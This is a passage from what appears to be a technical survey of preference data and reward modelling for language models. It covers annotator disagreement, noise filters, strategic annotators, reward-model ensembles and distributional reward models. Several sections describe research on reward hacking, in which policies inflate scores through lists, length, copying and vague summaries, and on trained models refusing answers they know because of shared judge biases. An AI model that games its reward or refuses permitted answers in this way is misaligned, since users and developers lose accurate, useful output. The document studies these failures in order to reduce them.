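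Replacing human annotators with a language model also hides disagreement. A model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. The judge also gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an underspecified prompt, but 6.94 to clarifying questions. Training on such scores could discourage these questions, which are often the better way to deal with ambiguity.

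### Removing noise can remove the minority

Developers usually look for careless annotators by checking who disagrees with everyone else. This is reasonable for questions of fact, but for questions of taste or values it also flags honest annotators who hold minority views.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common annotator filters on two datasets that kept the labels of known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the people as spammers. In the other dataset, 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered 16 questions about their working lives were spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. When they removed more than about 5% of annotators, all three filters moved the average label further from that of the genuine annotators.

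The filters failed because they were designed for spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most popular answer often agrees with the majority, and so passes a filter based on agreement.

A 5% limit on removals would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350, because it allows the removal of only six people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend evidence that does not depend on opinions, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with a known answer. Their results come from only two datasets. The other 20 they considered were unsuitable, often because the spammers' labels no longer existed.

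Knowing which group each annotator belongs to makes the problem easier. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that estimates both a separate correct label for each group and how often each annotator ignores that label. In a test with 150 simulated annotators, split 80/20 into two groups, each of 500 items received five labels. Standard methods got steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more often, whereas NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, one of the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested.

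The simulation suits NUTMEG because it matches the method's assumption that members of a group all agree whenever they are paying attention. Members of real groups do not always agree, and NUTMEG treats dissent within a group as carelessness. It therefore protects the minorities that its users define as groups but may discard the views of smaller minorities within those groups. It also overestimates disagreement when disagreement is rare.

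### Asking the same person twice

Repeat questions offer a more direct test. Somebody with a settled preference should choose the same response next week, and somebody who was guessing often will not. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) turns this into an exact identity. Code the two possible choices as +1 and −1. Let μ be the average choice across everybody, and let τ be the variance between people's own long-run averages, so that τ is zero if everyone has the same tendencies. Then

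$$P(\text{two people differ}) = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad P(\text{one person differs from themselves}) = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

The formulas follow from the product of two choices, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so the probability of a mismatch is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person asked twice, because that person's choices share whatever is peculiar to them. A mismatch is therefore more likely between two people than within one person by τ/2, which is the part of the split that comes from lasting differences between people.

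An 80/20 vote, where μ is 0.6 and two randomly chosen people differ 32% of the time, can come from disagreement or from error. If 80% of people always choose one response and the rest always choose the other, nobody contradicts themselves and the whole 32% is disagreement. If everybody has the same preference but picks against it 20% of the time, none of the 32% is disagreement, and a person asked twice will contradict themselves 32% of the time.

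Annotators contradict themselves often enough that error can look like disagreement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. A population with a single shared preference and the same 32% rate of self-contradiction would produce an 80/20 vote. When the original preference was slight, people repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. Ten people is a very small sample, but Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four other language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about a quarter of the time.

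Some of this inconsistency arises because the content gives people nothing to have a preference about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models, for cases where one person had given clearly different scores to identical content. In 57% of these cases, the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. For example, one annotator gave a score of 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. Only one case appeared to be a real change of preference.

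Repeating a question to the same annotator catches only random mistakes. An annotator who believes a false claim will reward it every time, and one who always reads an ambiguous prompt the same way will appear to hold a firm minority preference. Annotators who remember their earlier choice may also repeat it to seem consistent. Asking annotators to explain their choices can expose some misunderstandings, but the explanations need careful interpretation. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences, which suggests that people will sometimes accept a choice they never made.

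### How many annotators an item needs

Even annotators who make no errors can miss a minority preference if there are too few of them. If the minority makes up a fraction m of the population, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen annotators belongs to it is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With four annotators per item and a 5% minority, that chance is 18.5%, so more than four items in five have no minority annotator. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 annotators per item.

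Larger minorities are easier to find but still hard to measure. If 80% of people prefer one response, the share observed among n annotators has an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 / n. With four annotators that is 0.04, or a typical error of 20 percentage points. The four will be unanimous 41% of the time and tied 15%. This also limits how well anyone can test a reward model, since one that predicted exactly 80% would still appear to have an average squared error of 0.04 against four votes.

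| Dataset | Size | Annotators per item | Chance that a 5% minority appears | Typical error on an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1 | 5% | 40 points |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 20,148 posts | 3 | 14% | 23 points |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 pairs | 4 | 18.5% | 20 points |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | 14–23% | 18–23 points |
| Community Alignment (shared prompts) | 2,582 prompts | at least 10 | at least 40% | at most 13 points |
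| DICES-350 (safety) | 350 conversations | 123 | 99.8% | 4 points |

One label per item cannot show whether people disagree about that item. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means covering fewer items, and the datasets with the most labels per item tend to be the smallest. Two labels per item are enough to estimate how often people disagree across a dataset, but too few to identify which items they disagree about. Even with many labels per item, the percentage of people who chose each answer does not show whether the same people are in the minority each time.

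Dataset publishers sometimes remove evidence of disagreement. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, and both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref provided only combined labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses two other datasets with several labels per comparison, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

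### Training on split votes

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether using the votes better could preserve minority judgements in HateXplain. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

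The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification. The first learned the majority's label for each post. The second learned "soft" labels that recorded the split, so a 2–1 vote became 67% and 33%. The third had a shared core and a separate output, or head, for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. To classify a new post, they averaged all the heads' predictions.

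| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Predictions matching a dissenting annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

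Soft labels made almost no difference. Separate heads made the model less confident when it was wrong, but also less accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues report that about 70% of every model's predictions on disputed posts still matched the majority. That figure may be too high, because it appears to include every prediction that did not match a dissenter. If they scored accuracy against the majority label, as seems likely, only 55–58% of predictions matched the majority, and 12–15% matched neither the majority nor a dissenter.

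The researchers note that averaging the heads combines the annotators' views again, so it can erase minority predictions that individual heads had learned. Jury learning, an alternative, lets the user decide how much weight each group gets, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information it requires. The study therefore shows only that three ways of producing one answer per post all favour the majority. The researchers draw the broader conclusion that the remedy must come earlier, in how people label the data, but the study does not establish this because they never examined what the separate heads had learned before averaging.

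Muhumuza and colleagues also tried to rule out carelessness. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the highlighted words were the same, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the splits, though someone can read a post carefully and still waver between two neighbouring labels. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators are too few to separate lasting differences from noise.

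Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, examined how differences between annotators carry over to the language model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did.

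The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of different sizes on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from White rather than Black participants, led to slightly more emotional awareness. So the choice of annotators affects the finished model, but the effects are modest, and people within each group also differed a good deal from one another.

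How Ali and colleagues handled disagreement mattered more. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242. The reduction was 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, 0.146 when they used one rater's opinion, and 0.039 when they used only the items all raters agreed on. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer.

In this experiment, keeping every rating may have worked better than majority voting because it used everyone's rating in some form, rather than because it preserved disagreement. Training on the average rating lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or by how much. Requiring full agreement also discards most of the data, since raters differed on about 85% of items. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity. A less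 toxic model may not serve minorities better, and the experiment did not include their judgments of the trained models.

### When every response offered is alike

Annotators can only choose among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the data record a preference about wording.

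To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. They used two dimensions from research on global values, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security and survival to self-expression. People varied widely within every country. The models' English responses were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. A set of four responses sampled in the usual way included a traditional one just 15% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because it changed the wording of responses more than the values they expressed.

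Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking a single model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether the new sets made preferences easier to learn. They took the prompts from PRISM, had a language model choose responses according to one of the four values, and trained other models on the choices. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions little more often than chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated samples from just one model, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. This shows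 that the data can teach a preference, but because the same language model chose the training responses and judged the results, it doesn't show that real people would be happier.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several judgements per pair, although Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several people judge the same prompts. Community Alignment does have more annotators per shared prompt, with at least ten on each.

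More varied responses probably also reduce noise, since people often choose inconsistently between two responses they find almost equally good. But the variety still depends on the sampling model, and a view it never generates won't appear in the preference data. Deliberately contrasting responses also produce more disagreement than ordinary ones would. The resulting vote shares show what people prefer when the responses differ substantially, but are a poor estimate of how often people would object to the model's usual answers.

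### Votes meant to influence the result

All of this assumes that annotators report what they prefer. An annotator who cares about the finished model may do better by exaggerating. In the earlier example, 51% of annotators rank the three responses A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A. The reward model puts B first, with a Borda count of 74.5%. If the 51% pretend to like B least, its count falls to 49% while A's stays at 51%, and A wins. Repeat questions would not expose these annotators, because they would give the same false answer each time.

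Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. They prove that existing methods are not strategyproof, including one based on the max-min objective. This is unsurprising, because max-min gives more influence to a group that appears badly served. They also construct a case in which a method that maximises average reward produces an almost arbitrarily bad result because one dishonest annotator feigns a strong opinion about something nobody cares about.

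With k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. These results describe what could happen. They do not show that paid annotators misreport strategically, and many probably care more about finishing quickly.

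Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a separate reward function to each annotator, takes the median of the weights they place on each feature of a response, and chooses a policy using a cautious estimate of that median. Under some further assumptions, annotators gain little by lying, and less as each of them labels more data. Moving an extreme value further out does not change the median, which limits the effect of exaggeration but also means that the median does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. If three annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and two give it −5, the average is −1.4 but the median is 1, whether or not the two are telling the truth.

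## Ensembles trained on the same pooled data

The simplest ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same pooled comparisons. Researchers built these ensembles to prevent *reward hacking*, not to capture several points of view. In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, while training moves the policy towards responses that no annotator has seen. The model's scores are least reliable for these unseen responses, and training reinforces those that score too high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of preference training, describes methods that penalise responses with untrustworthy scores, which reduces what the policy gains by exploiting errors. An ensemble is one way to find such responses. If its members make different mistakes, a response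 that one member scores too high will probably get lower scores from the others.

### Building the members and combining their scores

Something has to make the members differ, because identical training runs would produce identical scores.

| Construction | What differs between members | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seeds | Random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons | Several reward models to train and run |
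| Pretraining seeds | The whole pretraining run, including the sample of text | Several language models to pretrain |
| Several heads on one backbone | Only the final layer, which turns the network's features into a score | Little more than one reward model |
| Averaged weights | Several training runs, merged by averaging their parameters | Several reward models to train, one to run |

Averaging the weights leaves a single reward model, so developers can no longer see where the original models disagreed. The other constructions need a rule for turning several scores into one. For example, all five members of an ensemble might give response X a score of 2, while four give response Y a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 9.

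| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.6 | Y |
| Median | 2 | 1 | X |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | X |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2 | −0.6 | X |

Under the mean, one extreme score puts Y ahead. The other rules limit the effect of the 9, on the assumption that it is probably a mistake. Taking the minimum resembles the max-min objective, but the lowest score here comes from one of five reward models trained on the same data, not from the worst-served group of people.

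In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the median and minimum are meaningless unless the members' scores share a scale. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so one member could score both responses 100 points higher than another member and fit the votes equally well. They therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

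The choice of rule matters little. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually best or nearly best. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained four reward models with different seeds on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model. On a test of helpfulness, a single reward model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the mean, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty all scored between 54.6% and 55.0%. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) used five existing reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer 10% of the time, and no other rule did reliably better. This test is weak because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

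### Different seeds, shared mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues ran what is still the main experiment on how ensemble members should differ. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

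The reward models performed similarly on data like their training data. The largest ones predicted annotators' choices between Reddit summaries with 71.4% accuracy on average, and the standard deviation across them was only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best Reddit summary from a set of candidates. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with an ordinary one from the reference policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles that averaged their members' scores did better, winning 87.3% of the time when the members had different fine-tuning seeds and 90% when they had different pretraining seeds.

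Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the reference policy and exposed more hacking. With single reward models, and often with fine-tuning-seed ensembles, the larger reward model's scores eventually fell even as the training objective improved. With pretraining-seed ensembles, this happened only at the smallest size. But the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's mistakes. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not been trained on those comparisons revealed more hacking. Fu and Xue report less hacking with a reward model merged from several specialised parts, but the same caution applies because their larger evaluating model was also trained on the same preference data.

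Some mistakes survived even in the pretraining-seed ensembles. In the annotators' data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses were in list form. After the model was trained against the ensemble, about 50% of its responses were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary is less likely to contain a factual error. Every ensemble member gave these features high scores, so combining the scores did not discourage them.

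These examples are probably not all errors of the same kind. The lists look like a mistake, since annotators had shown no preference for them. But annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. The policy may have exaggerated those preferences because the reward models overrated them, or because training amplifies even a correctly measured majority preference, as it does in preference collapse. An ensemble could help with the overrating if its members made different errors, but it could not correct the amplification.

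Afrin and Shihab's formula for the variance of an ensemble's average error shows how much shared mistakes limit averaging:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

J is the number of members, σ² is the variance of each member's error and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, ten members reduce the variance to a tenth. If the correlation is 0.5, ten members reduce it to 55% and a thousand members only to 50%. In one of their tests with existing reward models, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

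No one can find an error that all the ensemble members share by looking at where they disagree. If every member overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Using different model families does not guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from different developers while training a model on maths problems. The model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its average score kept rising. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when language-model judges share an unfounded doubt about a kind of answer, the trained model refuses to give such answers even when it knows them. Using a jury of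 several judges does not remove the refusal.

### Why more members do not add viewpoints

Minority preferences would disappear even if every model in the ensemble made no errors. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, the score gap that best matches their votes is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A different seed changes a member's starting weights or the order in which it sees the comparisons, but not the votes it is trained to match. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, every member's score gap approaches 0.85 in the majority's favour as the data grow. Even a hundred perfectly trained members would therefore all favour the majority's response. With more than two responses, the scores follow the Borda count, but all the members still approach the same scores.

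A member can favour the minority's response only if its error exceeds 0.85 in that direction. If no member does, the mean, median and minimum all preserve the majority's order. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean can reverse that order. Suppose four members give the majority's response 0.1, the fifth gives it 10, and all five give the minority's response 0. The majority's response then scores −1.88 and loses because one member's score is erratic, not because anybody objects to the response.

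Penalizing responses on which ensemble members disagree could harm minorities. Members tend to disagree most where data are scarce, and data are often scarce for uncommon languages and unusual requests. The penalty would lower the scores of good responses there, even if the people who want those responses agree with one another.

Members trained on the same votes also share any sampling error in those votes. Ten annotators drawn from the 70/30 population have about a 5% chance of producing a majority for the less popular response, in which case every member learns the wrong ranking. Giving each member its own ten annotators would make the members more varied. About 5% of them would rank the minority's response higher and another 10% would have tied votes, but matching the population would require 30% to rank it higher. With fifty annotators each, fewer than one member in a thousand would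 do so.

### Could the differences still track disagreement?

Real reward models are trained on limited data, and the resulting errors might help show where people disagree. When people are evenly divided between two responses, the correct score gap is close to zero, so a small error is enough to reverse it. The gap is large and hard to reverse when nearly everyone agrees. Ensemble members should therefore disagree about which response is better more often when people are more evenly divided. The next table shows the percentage of members that would favour the minority's response if their errors in the score gap were independent and normally distributed.

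| Annotators' split | Standard deviation of error 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 70/30 | about 0% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 80/20 | about 0% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 90/10 | about 0% | about 0% | 9% |

In the last column, the ensemble has almost perfect pairwise calibration because the logistic curve that turns scores into vote shares has nearly the same shape as a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of about 1.65. An ensemble with the right amount of training noise could therefore reproduce the vote shares even if no member has learned what the minority wants.

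However, nothing in training keeps the noise at that level, and better data would reduce it. Different members would also favour the minority on different questions, so no member would represent a group's pattern of preferences across questions. Averaging the scores would bring back the gap of 0.85.

A member's errors might be correlated across questions. One seed might produce a member that rewards brevity and another a member that rewards detail, so that each happens to match some people's taste. Eisenstein's reward models made different choices on new responses, which suggests that something like this is possible. But the number of members with a given tendency would depend on the training process, not on how many people share the taste. Eisenstein's models also diverged mainly on responses unlike the ones annotators had compared, whereas human disagreement is already present in the annotators'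 votes.

An ensemble also cannot distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who are evenly split, because its members would disagree about which response is better equally often in both cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that small score gaps did not help identify disputed pairs, but they tested only single reward models, and the spread of an ensemble's scores might work better. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related even to its own errors.

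### What ten heads disagree about

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report that reward models trained on the same data gave widely varying scores to the same response. They trained one reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on about 50,000 comparisons from public datasets. They then added nine more scoring heads, froze the rest of the network and trained the ten heads together. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4 on each of four test sets. The gap between two responses' scores also varied from head to head, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

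A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, which is large enough for the heads to disagree about many pairs. This disagreement probably comes from training noise. Because the network is frozen, each head is a logistic regression on the same 2,048 features, which has only one best solution given enough varied data. Ten heads trained to convergence would therefore give the same scores.

These heads were trained for half a pass through the data. At the reported learning rate and number of steps, each weight in a head could move by only about 0.02, so some of the spread may be left over from random starting values. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to limited data and randomness in training. Their data cannot show whether it also reflects disagreement between people, because both the training and test sets record only a single preference for each pair of responses.

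They multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score, so the policy stays closer to the reference where the heads disagree. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with this method and 80 without it. As intended, the method made training more reliable. Only 5% of the copies trained with it scored below the reference policy, compared with 29% of those trained without it, while the average scores did not differ significantly.

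In another experiment, large language models prompted to stand for a diverse population replaced the heads. These models gave a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value and were instructed to widen the range if people were likely to disagree. The variance now represented a language model's guess about disagreement, yet the training method handled it exactly like noise. It kept the policy near the reference on divisive texts, which helps a minority only if the reference policy already serves it well.

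### Weighting members by their confidence

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, give more weight to the members that are most confident about an input. Each member first converts the input into a probability distribution over internal features, then computes a score from it. If the member has learned little about the input, this distribution stays close to a fixed reference. Confidence is the KL divergence D between the two, and the combined score is

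$$\hat r(y) = \sum_i G_i(y)\, r_i(y), \qquad G_i(y) = \frac{e^{D_i(y)}}{\sum_j e^{D_j(y)}}$$

The weights are exponential, so a member whose divergence is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. Xue and colleagues introduced the ensemble to reduce the influence of outlying data. They also imposed a strong penalty that pulls every internal distribution towards the reference, which narrows the range of scores.

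The tests used simulated robots that learned to walk or handle objects. One hundred scripted annotators compared clips of the robots' behaviour. Some annotators chose partly at random, some gave too much weight to immediate results, and each reversed up to 20% of its choices. On one walking task, an existing method scored about 1,000 with a perfect teacher but around half that with these annotators. The new method recovered almost all of the loss. Replacing its confidence weights with a plain average made training much less stable.

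All hundred annotators were imperfect judges of a single true reward, so every disagreement in the experiment came from a mistake. If thirty of them had consistently wanted the robot to walk differently, recovering the gait that the other seventy preferred would have meant overriding the thirty. Xue and colleagues say that capturing people's different intentions is a separate problem.

Confidence weighting cannot detect consistent dissent. A member's confidence measures how much it has learned about an input, not how many people agree, so it can be high even where people are divided. On a 70/30 question, the member would be confident in a gap of 0.85 for the majority. A preference that appears in only a few comparisons would probably be captured even less well, since the strong pull towards the reference limits what the member can learn from so little data.

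### Less over-optimisation, same favourite

Same-data ensembles might still help minorities indirectly, by reducing reward errors. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the correct reward gap on a 70/30 question gives the majority's response odds of about 4,800 to 1. If a reward model overestimates the gap by 0.5, the odds rise to about 700,000 to 1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show in general that reward errors enter the policy through an exponential, and that a weaker KL penalty magnifies them. They also prove that when n reward models are averaged, the policy's expected reward falls short of its ideal level by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

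The proof assumes that the ensemble members are right on average, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. They define the ideal reward by a single user's preferences. In a divided population, the members' average approaches the pooled score, so even a perfect ensemble would favor the majority's response by 4,800 to 1 and give the minority's 0.02% of the probability.

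Removing random error can even reduce the minority's average share. If single reward models had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in twenty would rank the minority's response first, and policies trained on those models would give it most of the probability. Averaged over many training runs, the response would get about 5%. This would help the minority little, because most of the finished models would still almost never give its answer.

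A better reason to expect some benefit is that an ensemble may let developers keep the policy closer to the reference model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained with pretraining-seed ensembles stayed closer to the reference while matching or beating the win rates of the others. If developers could then raise beta from 0.1 to 0.5 without losing quality, the minority's share on the 70/30 question would rise from 0.02% to about 16%. This benefit is untested, since the experiments measured average quality and reward, not how often the policies gave a minority's preferred answer.

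Banerjee and colleagues' variance-scaled penalty could slow collapse in a similar way, though only while the reward model is uncertain. If both responses have the same variance σ², their formula raises the vote odds to the power of 1/(βσ²) instead of 1/β. With β = 0.1 and σ² = 4, the power falls from 10 to 2.5, and the minority's response gets about 11% of the probability. But more data would reduce the variance, and once it fell below 1, the method would amplify the majority more than ordinary training does.

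## Reward models that predict a range of scores

A single reward model can learn to predict a distribution of scores for each response, an approach Siththaranjan and colleagues call *distributional preference learning*. They intend the spread of the distribution to represent hidden context rather than model uncertainty, so more data should not shrink it to zero. By contrast, the spread of scores across an ensemble trained on the same data mostly reflects training noise.

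### Two ways to describe the spread

The *mean-and-variance* form has two outputs for each response: the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. To predict a vote, the method draws a score for each response and compares them. The difference between two independent normal scores is also normal, so when an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y_1)^2+\sigma(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

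where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A close vote can mean either that the two means are close or that the spreads are wide.

The *categorical* form fixes a set of evenly spaced score levels u₁ to uₙ and learns the probability pᵢ(y) that a response's score is at level i. Its loss adds up the probability of every combination of levels in which y₁ wins:

$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(y_1)\,p_j(y_2)\,w_{ij}$$

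Here w is 1 if y₁'s level is higher, 0 if it is lower and ½ if the two levels are equal.

Only the categorical form can represent two peaks. Suppose 70% of people score response X at +2 and the other 30% score it at −2, while everyone scores response Y at 0.5. A normal distribution with X's true mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 1.83 has a single peak at 0.8, a score that nobody gives. It also predicts that 56.5% of people prefer X to Y, when 70% do. To match the 70%, training would have to distort the mean or the standard deviation. The categorical form can put 70% of the probability on a high level and 30% on a low one.

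### Losing track of who likes what

Both forms draw the two responses' scores independently, as if a different person had rated each one. Suppose a response Z reverses X, scoring +2 with the 30% who dislike X and −2 with the 70% who like it. Under independent draws, X beats Z 49% of the time, loses 9% of the time and ties 42% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 70%, which matches its share of the real vote.

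The fit would be just as good for a population in which liking X was unrelated to liking Z, as long as people with no preference chose at random. In that population, only 9% of people would dislike X and like Z, compared with 30% in the real one. The predicted distributions can therefore show that X is divisive, but not that the people who dislike X want Z.

Independent draws can also make the model understate disagreement. Suppose everybody finds a reworded version of X slightly better, so that it scores +2.1 with the 70% and −1.9 with the 30%. Everybody would vote for the new version, but independent draws from the correct distributions give it only 79% of the vote. To predict a unanimous vote, the model has to narrow the distributions, which makes both versions look less divisive than they are. This could easily happen, because responses sampled from one language model often resemble each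 other.

### Choosing cautiously

Training a policy still requires a single number for each response. The mean is the obvious choice, but Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a more cautious one, a low quantile of the distribution. The 10% quantile, for example, is the lowest score with at least 10% of the distribution at or below it. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. This is much like the variance penalties on same-data ensembles, except that the spread now represents disagreement.

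| Response | Score from 70% of people | Score from 30% of people | Mean | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +2 | −2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | −2 | +2 | −0.8 | −2 |

X has the highest mean score and Y has the highest 10% quantile, so neither rule selects Z. Choosing by the quantile instead of the mean raises the minority's score from −2 to 0.5. They avoid a response they dislike, but they still don't get Z, the one they want. For both groups to get +2, the model would have to give X to some users and Z to others, and the score distributions do not show which users want which response.

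Neither rule produces a policy with several favoured answers. With a beta of 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, training on the mean gives X about 95% of the probability, and training on the 10% quantile gives Y almost all of it. A 90% quantile would score both X and Z at +2. But it would give the same score to any answer that slightly more than a tenth of people loved, however much everyone else hated it.

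The choice of quantile also determines how large a minority must be for its objections to affect the score. If only 5% of people disliked X, its 10% quantile would be +2 and X would win. A 1% quantile would protect that 5%, but a few careless votes could then determine a response's score.

Scoring responses by a low quantile helps minorities who want to avoid something, but it can hurt those who want something the majority mildly dislikes. In the college-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant had the higher average benefit but was one unit worse for each well-off user. If leaving the grant out scores 0 with everybody, the 10% quantile for mentioning it is −1, so the response that leaves it out gets the higher score.

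### A test with two labelling objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The two halves contained different kinds of prompt, so a reward model could predict the objective from the prompt alone. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the original annotators, its choices matched theirs only 63% of the time, so the labels were also quite noisy.

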